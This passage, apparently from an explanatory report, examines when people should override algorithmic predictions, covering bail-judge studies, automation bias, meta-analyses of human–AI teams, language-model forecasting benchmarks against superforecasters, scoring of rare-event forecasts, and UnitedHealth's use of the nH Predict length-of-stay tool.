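These shares depend on extending the trend to defendants whom nobody released, but several ways of extending it gave similar results. If the analysis ignored the random assignment of judges, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The findings also held when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent offences, so the judges were probably not just pursuing a different goal.

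The better judges had similar backgrounds and years of experience to the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for similar-looking defendants. The difference lay in how they used information outside the formula. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

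The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, these judges detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable drop in misconduct. The better judges more often ordered addiction treatment or counselling instead of money bail. If these conditions work, part of the better judges' advantage came from preventing misconduct, and the results overstate how much better they were at predicting it.

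The study estimates what share of judges beat the algorithm, but its figures for most individual judges are too uncertain to show which ones do. A court therefore cannot use the study to pick its best six judges and leave overrides to them.

### Zombie predictions and automation bias

Sometimes everyone in a courtroom knows something that a risk score doesn't take into account. Suppose a court starts sending defendants text reminders, and the share of one group who miss their hearings falls from 20% to 14%. A formula fitted to older records would still put their risk at 20%. John Logan Koepke and David Robinson, in *Danger Ahead* (2018), called such forecasts "zombie predictions" because they reflect conditions that a reform has ended. Judges who rely on them may keep detaining people for a risk that the reform has already reduced.

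A judge who knows about the reminders has a good reason to override the score, but the reason applies to every defendant in the group. If each judge adjusts the score separately, similar defendants will be treated differently. Refitting the formula on newer records corrects the score for everyone, though the court has to wait for those records. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the agency had updated its tool several times.

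People might not correct an outdated or altered tool. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when available information shows it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, from errors of commission, when a person acts on a false flag. The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, when people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it is still more accurate than they are.

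*Risk Assessment as Policy* gives an example of automation bias in American immigration detention. In June 2017, a tool that advised officers on whom to detain stopped recommending release. Recommendations to detain became much more common, but officers overrode them only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release people. However, the officers may have followed the tool because they took the change as an instruction from above, not because they trusted its accuracy.

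A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it from blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied judges who received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40%, apparently because it made leniency less risky for the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) found that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed.

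Long use of a tool could also weaken the skill workers need to overrule it well. The Allegheny screeners had learned to assess families without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work after the tool's arrival would be as good at catching its errors. The two randomized trials in child protection lasted 17 and 14 months, too short to answer this question. An agency could find out by hiding the score in a random sample of cases each year and tracking the quality of its workers' decisions.

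### Reasoning against the data

*Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI can only extend patterns in past data, while many important decisions require "counter-to-data" reasoning. People can doubt evidence that looks conclusive, form a theory about why it is wrong and run an experiment to produce new evidence. The main example is Airbnb, whose founders believed that strangers would stay in each other's homes although investors and hotel experts saw no evidence for it. The founders tested ways to create trust, such as ratings. The article adds that venture capitalists who rely on data tend to back companies that resemble past successes, and that those companies are less likely to become major successes.

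Some of the article's evidence is out of date. It cites simple visual puzzles that people solved better than AI models at the time, but newer models are much better at such puzzles. The Airbnb example also has a selection problem. People remember Airbnb because it succeeded, and we can't infer from one success how many founders ignored similar evidence and failed.

The bail results count against overruling risk scores as a general rule. Most of the judges who overruled them made worse decisions. Those who did better seem to have used additional facts about the defendant, as the Allegheny screeners did when they checked the database. Meehl's broken leg is also an additional fact, and a formula that included it would give the right answer.

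The article says that AI suits well-defined, recurring problems with plenty of data. Bail decisions fit that description but are also highly consequential for the defendant, so the importance of a decision is a poor guide to whether a person should overrule the model. The argument for overruling it is stronger when few comparable cases exist or conditions have just changed. For example, a judge in the first week of a bail reform has reason to expect fewer missed hearings before there is any data on the change.

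### More than 100 experiments on people and AI

The studies of agencies and courts cover only a few kinds of decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, on tasks ranging from diagnosing disease to spotting fake reviews. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Around 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

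| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creative tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

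People usually did better with AI's help than alone, but when the AI was better than they were, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. Two tasks from the same research group show this. People sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%.

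If people and the AI had made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right about 95% of the time for birds and 88% for reviews. Both tasks therefore left plenty of room for improvement, but only the people sorting birds knew when to trust themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

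The averages apply less directly to courts and agencies, even though a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer in more than 95% of the systems in the review, as in bail and child protection. Many of the participants were students or online workers, and most experiments gave them no private information comparable to a caller's account of a child's injuries. The experiments also predate today's much stronger models. If AI now outperforms people in more tasks, overriding it probably does harm in more of them, unless people have information that the AI lacks.

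Combining separate judgements may work better than letting a person overrule the machine. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled the diagnoses of doctors and AI models were more accurate than doctors alone or models alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. Averaging helps epidemic forecasters less because their models tend to make the same mistakes. But the diagnosis study gave doctors and models the same written facts, so it could not measure what doctors learn from examining a patient.

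### When an override is likely to help

An override is most likely to help when the person has relevant information the model lacks. The Colorado teams had the new allegation, the Allegheny screeners had the correct records, and Zillow's pricing analysts had photographs of the house. But extra information does not guarantee a better decision. The bail judges all received the same kind of report, and most used it badly. An agency can check whether overrides work by recording the reason for each one and comparing the outcomes. If a reason proves reliable, the developers can add it to the model.

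People also need to find out how their decisions turned out. Bail judges may hear when someone they wrongly released is arrested again, but they never learn that they detained someone wrongly. The weaker judges' reaction to violent crimes by other defendants is what one would expect if they hear mainly about one kind of error. None of these studies tested whether better feedback improves overrides, so the case for it is less certain than the case for extra information.

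People need time to find the extra facts and weigh them. In Colorado, the score's benefits came mostly in complicated cases, such as those a team discussed for at least 15 minutes. The bail judges usually decided from the written report before speaking to the defendant, and the hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. Legally requiring human oversight will achieve little in such a court unless judges also have time to ask questions.

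## Language models that forecast world events

The risk scores that caseworkers and judges overrule use a fixed list of inputs. They leave out other information, such as a caller's description of an injury, which people and large language models can read. To forecast whether two countries will go to war by June, a language model can search the day's news and the history of similar disputes, much as a human analyst would. Researchers call this judgmental forecasting, and until recently only people could do it well.

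The usual human standard is the superforecaster. The name comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research in the 2010s identified a small group of people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) note in *AIA Forecaster* that superforecasters are rare, do better than the average of a crowd, and often outperform experts in the experts' own subject.

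### How a forecasting system works

*AIA Forecaster* describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a language model work separately on the same question, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates in March. Each copy chooses its own searches, using the results of one to choose the next, then gives a probability and its written reasoning.

The copies often disagree, because one has missed an important article or started from the wrong base rate. Averaging their forecasts improves accuracy a lot. When Alur and colleagues had another model read all the forecasts and choose a final number, the result was less accurate than the plain average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They had more success with a "supervisor" that finds where the copies disagree, searches for facts that would settle the disagreements, and then produces a combined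 forecast.

The last step adjusts the probability. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, so an event with a true probability of 85% may get a forecast of 60%. They correct this with Platt scaling, a formula of the same form as the one in Google Flu Trends:

log odds of the final forecast = a + b × log odds of the first forecast

Developers fit a and b to past forecasts. If a is 0 and b is 2, the formula squares the odds. A forecast of 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) becomes 69% (2.25 to 1), and a forecast of 90% becomes 98.8%.

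Two teams that tied in January 2026 used different methods, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The system from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, splits the question into sub-questions, searches for news on each and discards old or irrelevant articles. Several models then make forecasts, and another model studies their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Cassi doesn't adjust that forecast for calibration because it finds that current models are already fairly well calibrated. The other team, xAI, let its model search the web, ran it eight times and averaged the answers.

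These systems are fast and cheap. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking one whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance after five minutes, for $8. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but nobody will know before 2040 whether they were right.

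### ForecastBench

A model tested on past events may have already read about the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem with ForecastBench, a contest in which nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, explains that the institute issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated data. One might ask whether there will be more riots than usual in the Philippines over a certain 30 days. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One asked whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a given date. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, a dollar if an event happens, so a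 price of 36 cents implies a probability of about 36%.

Plain Brier scores can't rank forecasters who answer different questions, because some questions are harder. For market questions, the institute therefore subtracts the market's score from the forecaster's. Suppose the market gives an event a 70% chance and it happens. The market scores 0.09, and a forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04, for an adjusted score of −0.05. If the market had said 95%, the same forecast would get an adjusted score of +0.0375, meaning the forecaster did worse than the market.

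Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute treats each score as the sum of a forecaster's usual error and a question's difficulty, and estimates both from all the results together. This allows it to compare forecasters who answered different questions. If model A was 0.02 worse than the superforecasters on the questions they shared, and model B was later 0.02 better than model A, then model B is rated equal to the superforecasters. Each step in an indirect comparison like this adds uncertainty.

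### From a clear lead to likely parity

In the first results, from 2024, the superforecasters came first and the median forecast of the general public came second, ahead of every language model. By October 2025, the public had dropped to 22nd. The superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. A perfect score is 0 and always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the superforecasters' score was 68% lower than that of someone who always answers 50%, and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower.

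GPT-4.5's score was little evidence of its own forecasting ability, though. The questions included the market price, and Bastani and colleagues found that the model mostly copied it. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Bastani and colleagues expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi's system was the best AI entrant and was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 41% of such comparisons. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with p-values of 0.14 to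 0.16. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters. A high p-value cannot prove that two forecasters are equal, and the institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### Is the comparison fair?

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, questions the comparison between superforecasters and AI systems. It points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, working largely alone, while the AI systems have improved ever since. Superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts, which makes them more accurate.

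This is a fair description of the test, although the benchmark uses the median of 39 superforecasters, which already captures some of the benefit of a group, and the old questions do not seem to have been unusually easy or hard. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) found that correcting for the mix of market questions would change the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006. Neither point shows how a team of superforecasters would do today with AI help. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

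Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey in which superforecasters raised a second objection, that with so many AI entrants, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. This is a good reason to distrust the exact position of the top system. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole trend, since entries from three separate developers were level with the superforecasters in July, and 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary table of dataset questions.

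Leakage is a problem for other claims of parity. Alur and colleagues reported in 2025 that their system equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench questions. But they tested it after the outcomes were known, using a search tool meant to return only older articles, a cutoff that is hard to enforce. They built a program to catch leaks and added a small live test, in which the system was close to the market's accuracy. The official ForecastBench results avoid this problem because entrants submit their forecasts before the events.

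### Does anyone beat the market price?

A forecast that only repeats the market price is accurate but useless to anyone who can see the price. Dominus analysed 423,396 market forecasts on ForecastBench and found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests.

The benchmark's score uses the price on the deadline, whereas the forecasters' instructions contained a price from ten days earlier. Dominus is therefore not quite right to describe the comparison as one with the price the forecasters were shown. The later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. The institute told Dominus that it uses the later price because entrants with search tools can look it up. On the leaderboard, 69 of the 273 entries did better than the older price, although that count doesn't account for luck.

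The table uses the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so always answering 50% gives 50 and perfect forecasts give 100.

| Forecaster, market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, no price given | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, price given | 68.1 |
| Copying the price given | 70.9 |
| Copying the price at the deadline | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
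| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench scores from different dates are not comparable, because the scale depends on the whole pool of questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported an index of 80.3 for the superforecasters in spring 2026. The index has since fallen by almost five points, even though their forecasts have not changed.

The models in the first row did hardly better than a coin toss, but they had no access to news. The superforecasters had the market prices too, and used them. They and Cassi's system are the only entries that come close to a convincing lead over the market, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004 before correction. Dominus argues that neither needs the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start (though on only 57 questions),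 but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because it topped the same leaderboard.

Other evidence is mixed. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a little-known group called Vaticinus Research, finds that language models added almost no information to market prices over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, and that bigger models did not add more. Alur and colleagues found that their system was slightly less accurate than the market on 1,610 questions, but that a mixture of the two was more accurate than the market alone. Their system therefore had some information, or some way of weighing it, that the traders lacked. One start-up founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If true, this is compatible with Dominus's result, because a gambler can choose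 to bet only on prices that look wrong, while ForecastBench scores every question.

*Not So Fast* also describes a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market, and its explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the AI put it below 90%. The Fed did cut rates. The sample is small because the Fed decides on rates only eight times a year, and Good Judgment chose the example.

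### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests with fresh human forecasts, which avoids the problem of the frozen baseline. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 contest, in which ten professional forecasters and a large field of bots answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions and combined their forecasts, so luck on the 99 could not affect the choice. The professionals had three days per question and could discuss it, while the bots had only the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers.

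For an event that happens, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the bots' forecast was 60% and the professionals' was 70%, the bots score −15.4.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
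| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. A score of −1.25 means about 1% less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer result, with a p-value of 0.935 for the professionals' lead.

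In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding bots to the team made it worse, probably because most of the extra bots were weaker. A team of all 274 scored −12.08.

In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). The cup is a seasonal contest open to everyone, and Metaculus users had put the chance of an AI winning at 15%. It has only about 50 questions, so luck plays a large part in who wins. But together with the results from ForecastBench and the contests against professionals, the win is strong evidence that the best systems are now about as accurate as the best people on questions of this kind.

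It is harder to say whether the models will go further. Alexander quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because the remaining error is mostly irreducible. The results so far fit this prediction, but they also fit a steady rise that happens to be passing the human level now. The bots' gain between spring and summer was too small to distinguish from noise, so it doesn't help decide between the two.

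### Which questions go wrong

AI systems caught up on dataset questions first, in May 2026. These questions mostly require looking up a data series and calculating how often it changes by a given amount, which a program can do hundreds of times. Market questions are supposed to test judgement about new situations, but Good Judgment objects that many of them are really about data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

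On Metaculus in spring, the bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) but better on numerical ones (+3.47). Metaculus rightly warns against reading much into these figures, since there were only nine multiple-choice questions. The numerical score also slightly overstates the bots' skill, because the website rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the permitted range, and the bots are therefore not penalized for their worst answers.

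In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) writes that bots still can't open some web pages, sometimes misapply the rules of probability or give their own reasoning too much weight, and miss connections that a person would make. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on political questions. He now works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system read election results in Amharic from an Ethiopian government website to answer one question. He thinks people often use judgement in place of research that would take too long, and that a machine that can do the research needs less judgement.

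Conditional questions are a more serious weakness, because they matter most to anyone choosing a policy. An ordinary question might be whether crime will rise next year, and a conditional one whether it will rise if the city cuts its police budget. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on both kinds about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts at the institute thought the systems had since improved but were still behind superforecasters.

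Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what effect a policy would have. A weak economy may lead cities to cut police budgets and may also raise crime. Crime would then be higher after cuts even if the cuts had no effect on it. The institute plans to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

Very little is known about how well language models forecast over long horizons. The Metaculus questions of spring 2026 all had answers by May, and a new ForecastBench entry joins the main table after 50 days. ForecastBench includes a question on whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, but it can't count towards any score until it has an answer. Alexander asked two systems about a distant and strange event, a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks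 on data centres. They gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. He did not believe either estimate, and the published scores don't show whether forecasts like these can be trusted.

### A 1% disaster forecast at 0.1%

For somebody deciding whether to fund a campaign for such a treaty, a 2.2% chance is more than twice as good as a 1% chance. The two forecasts get almost the same Brier score, because plausible forecasts for rare events are all close together.

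Suppose some kind of disaster has a 1% chance of happening in each of 1,000 cases, so about ten will occur. One forecaster says 1% every time and another says 0.1%, which implies only one disaster. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term is irreducible error, here 0.0099. The second is zero for the good forecaster and 0.009², or 0.000081, for one who is wrong by a factor of ten. This difference is about 1/250 of the gap between the superforecasters and GPT-4.5 in 2025. If only one question in 20 concerned a rare disaster, the effect on the overall average would be 20 times smaller, too small to show on any leaderboard.

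The consequences can be large. If the disaster would cost a city $1 billion and $5 million would prevent it, the city should pay at a probability of 1%, because the expected loss would be $10 million. At 0.1%, the expected loss would be $1 million, and the city should decline.

Metaculus's logarithmic score is much stricter. Each time the disaster does not happen, the forecaster who said 0.1% gains 0.9 points on the one who said 1%. When it does happen, the forecaster who said 0.1% loses 230 points to the other. The average loss is 1.4 points per question, more than the entire gap between bots and professionals in spring 2026. But in a contest with 99 such questions, there is a 37% chance that no disaster happens and the worse forecaster scores higher on every question.

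The adjustments that improve average scores can make this problem worse. The version of Platt scaling that turns 60% into 69% also turns 1% into 0.01%. A developer could forbid forecasts below 1%, but then the system could not distinguish a 1% risk from one in a million. To check whether a system's small probabilities are right, researchers need to group thousands of questions about unlikely events by forecast and count how many of the events in each group happened.

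### When the world changes faster than forecasters expect

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of human forecasts about AI progress with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by then. AI had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems,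 was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median guess.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. Benchmark results tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, although it looks much smaller.

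Most of these misses follow from one mistake about how fast AI would improve, so ten bad forecasts are not ten separate pieces of evidence against superforecasters. Superforecasters also did better on some questions. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output yet. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the median superforecaster said 2028, the experts said 2030 and the public said 2033. The superforecasters' answer was the closest, though probably still too late.

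AI forecasters also seem to underestimate fast change. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Events with a 5% chance do happen, so this proves little alone, and some experts whom Alexander consulted don't think there is a special problem with forecasting AI. But the error is in the same direction as the others. Metaculus's standard instructions for its own bots tell them to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for most questions, and it raises average scores. But when change is fast, it makes the bots that follow it expect too little change, as the epidemic models did at turning points.

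## nH Predict: insurance cover and a predicted length of stay

nH Predict is a program that forecasts how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. There is no published record of its errors like the one forecasting contests keep for every entrant. The families of several patients are suing UnitedHealth Group, America's largest health insurer, for using these forecasts to decide when to stop paying for care.

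Medicare is the public health insurance for Americans over 65. The patients had its private alternative, Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer keeps what it does not spend on care. After a hospital stay, traditional Medicare covers up to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides rehabilitation. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, puts the average cost of a stay in a skilled nursing facility at about $14,650, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of nursing visits at home.

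### From similar patients to a discharge date

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, describe how the program works. It uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar patients in a database of 6 million past cases. It then produces a six-page report with an expected length of stay and a target discharge date. Staff run it while the patient is still in hospital and again on arrival at the nursing facility.

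In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need a stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress herself or use the toilet without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

The program belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages patients' care after they leave hospital, on behalf of insurers. UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion. naviHealth's customers have included UnitedHealth's insurer, UnitedHealthcare, and competitors such as Humana. When Ross and Herman investigated, naviHealth had published no study of the program's accuracy.

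### An average used as a limit

Suppose ten similar patients need 8, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 20, 26 and 36 days of care. The average, 16.6 days, is the single forecast with the smallest squared error. If the insurer stops paying after 17 days, seven patients are unaffected because they have already gone home. The other three lose 3, 9 and 19 days of cover, and the insurer pays for 135 days instead of 166.

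The forecast is too long for seven patients and too short for three, but these errors don't cancel out, because the insurer doesn't pay for unused days when someone recovers early. The limit therefore only reduces cover, and only for people who recover slowly. A reviewer given a range of 8 to 36 days would at least know that a patient still in bed on day 17 is not unusual.

The result is worse if the comparison group is too broad. Former case managers told Ross and Herman about a woman paralysed on her right side by a stroke. The program allotted her 20 days, while the average for severely impaired stroke patients is almost twice that. In another case, it predicted discharge after 13.2 days for a patient whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran for another 16 days.

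The database also records how long people stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Nursing homes used to profit from keeping patients longer than necessary, and an insurer can make stays too short. If payment stops on the predicted day and the patient goes home, the forecast looks perfect. This is a performative prediction, and it can shorten later forecasts. If the ten shortened stays replaced the originals in the database, the next forecast would be 13.5 days. A new limit of 14 days would then lower the following forecast to 12.4 days. Whether this happens with nH Predict is unknown, because naviHealth has not disclosed exactly where its data come from.

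### Staff measured on agreement

At naviHealth, case managers collect the medical records, run the program and recommend whether to continue cover. A doctor employed as a reviewer makes the final decision. Ross and Herman obtained internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the program predicted. Former employees said that missing the target could cost them their jobs, and one, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said naviHealth had fired her for failing to meet performance goals.

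A 1% target leaves very little room for judgement, even if it applies only to a case manager's average. If a case manager had 100 patients as varied as the ten above, the forecasts were right on average, and every patient got exactly the care they needed, the average stay would be within 1% of the forecast only about one time in six, so the case manager can reliably meet the target only by following the program.

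Overrides are most likely to help when people have information the program lacks, as the case managers often did. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that reviewers had ended cover for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading" everything they wrote. A naviHealth manager said the company was unaware of these complaints and trains reviewers to read the whole file.

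In response to the wider accusation, the company says that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations". It describes nH Predict as a guide to the care a patient may need, and says that cover depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. This can be true in the narrow sense that a doctor signs every denial, but the forecast can still determine the outcome of most cases if staff get into trouble for departing from it.

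Several former employees thought the forecasts were useful and blamed the way managers applied them. Most patients want to go home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. The Senate subcommittee cites studies in which Medicare Advantage members used less care after leaving hospital than other Medicare patients and did as well or better. Those studies mostly use data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. Average results can also be good even when the few patients who recover most slowly are seriously harmed.

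### Denials before and after naviHealth took over

The subcommittee's majority staff examined more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The staff's figures concern prior authorization, in which the insurer decides whether to pay for care before it begins. The table shows the share of requests that the insurers initially denied.

| Year | UnitedHealthcare, nursing facility | UnitedHealthcare, rehabilitation hospital | UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care hospital | Humana, nursing facility |
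|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% | 7.1% |
| 2020 | 4.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% | 4.5% |
| 2021 | 7.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% | 4.9% |
| 2022 | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% | 6.3% |

UnitedHealthcare denied about 3,000 requests for nursing facilities in 2019 and 34,000 in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. Its denial rate across all kinds of care rose only slightly, from 7.3% to 7.6%.

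The table does not show that nH Predict caused the rise, although the timing gives reason to suspect naviHealth. UnitedHealthcare's rate for nursing facilities had almost tripled by 2020, before naviHealth took over. Humana, which had a contract with naviHealth throughout, had a lower rate in 2022 than in 2019. UnitedHealthcare was also testing other automation. One model, which sorted requests into those to approve automatically and those for human review, led to more denials in early tests.

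The figures are also about admission, while the best-documented complaints about nH Predict are about ending a stay. Notes in a January 2022 UnitedHealthcare presentation connect the program to admission by describing a coordinator who completes nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the program did not decide admissions and that the presentation is wrong if it suggests otherwise. The subcommittee's staff relied on press reports about pressure to keep to predicted dates, and concluded that informal pressure is unlikely to appear in official records.

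### The lawsuit and the 90% error rate

*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* began in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. Lokken, who was 91, had broken his leg and ankle in a fall at home, and his doctor recommended physical therapy, according to Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealthcare relied on unrealistic forecasts, restricted employees from departing from them, and knew that the model had a 90% error rate. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that patients allegedly faced costs of up to $70,000. The plaintiffs want to represent a class that could include thousands of people in 21 states, according to Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*.

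The 90% figure comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that more than 90% of claim denials were reversed when patients appealed, as Zachary (2026) explains in *[ICYMI] Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct*. For denials of prior authorization, the alleged figure is more than 80%. The 90% figure can be misread as the share of all forecasts that are wrong, and social media posts were still spreading it as breaking news in September 2026, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

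The share of appealed denials that insurers reverse reveals little about their decisions as a whole. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for nursing facility care at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests, patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. For every 10,000 requests, that is 1,200 denials, 216 appeals and 205 reversals.

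If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 205 of the 1,200 denials were wrong, or 17%. Another 984 patients never appealed, and if all their denials were wrong too, the figure would be 99%. A 95% reversal rate is therefore compatible with wrongful denials making up anywhere from 17% to 99% of denials, or 2% to 12% of all 10,000 decisions.

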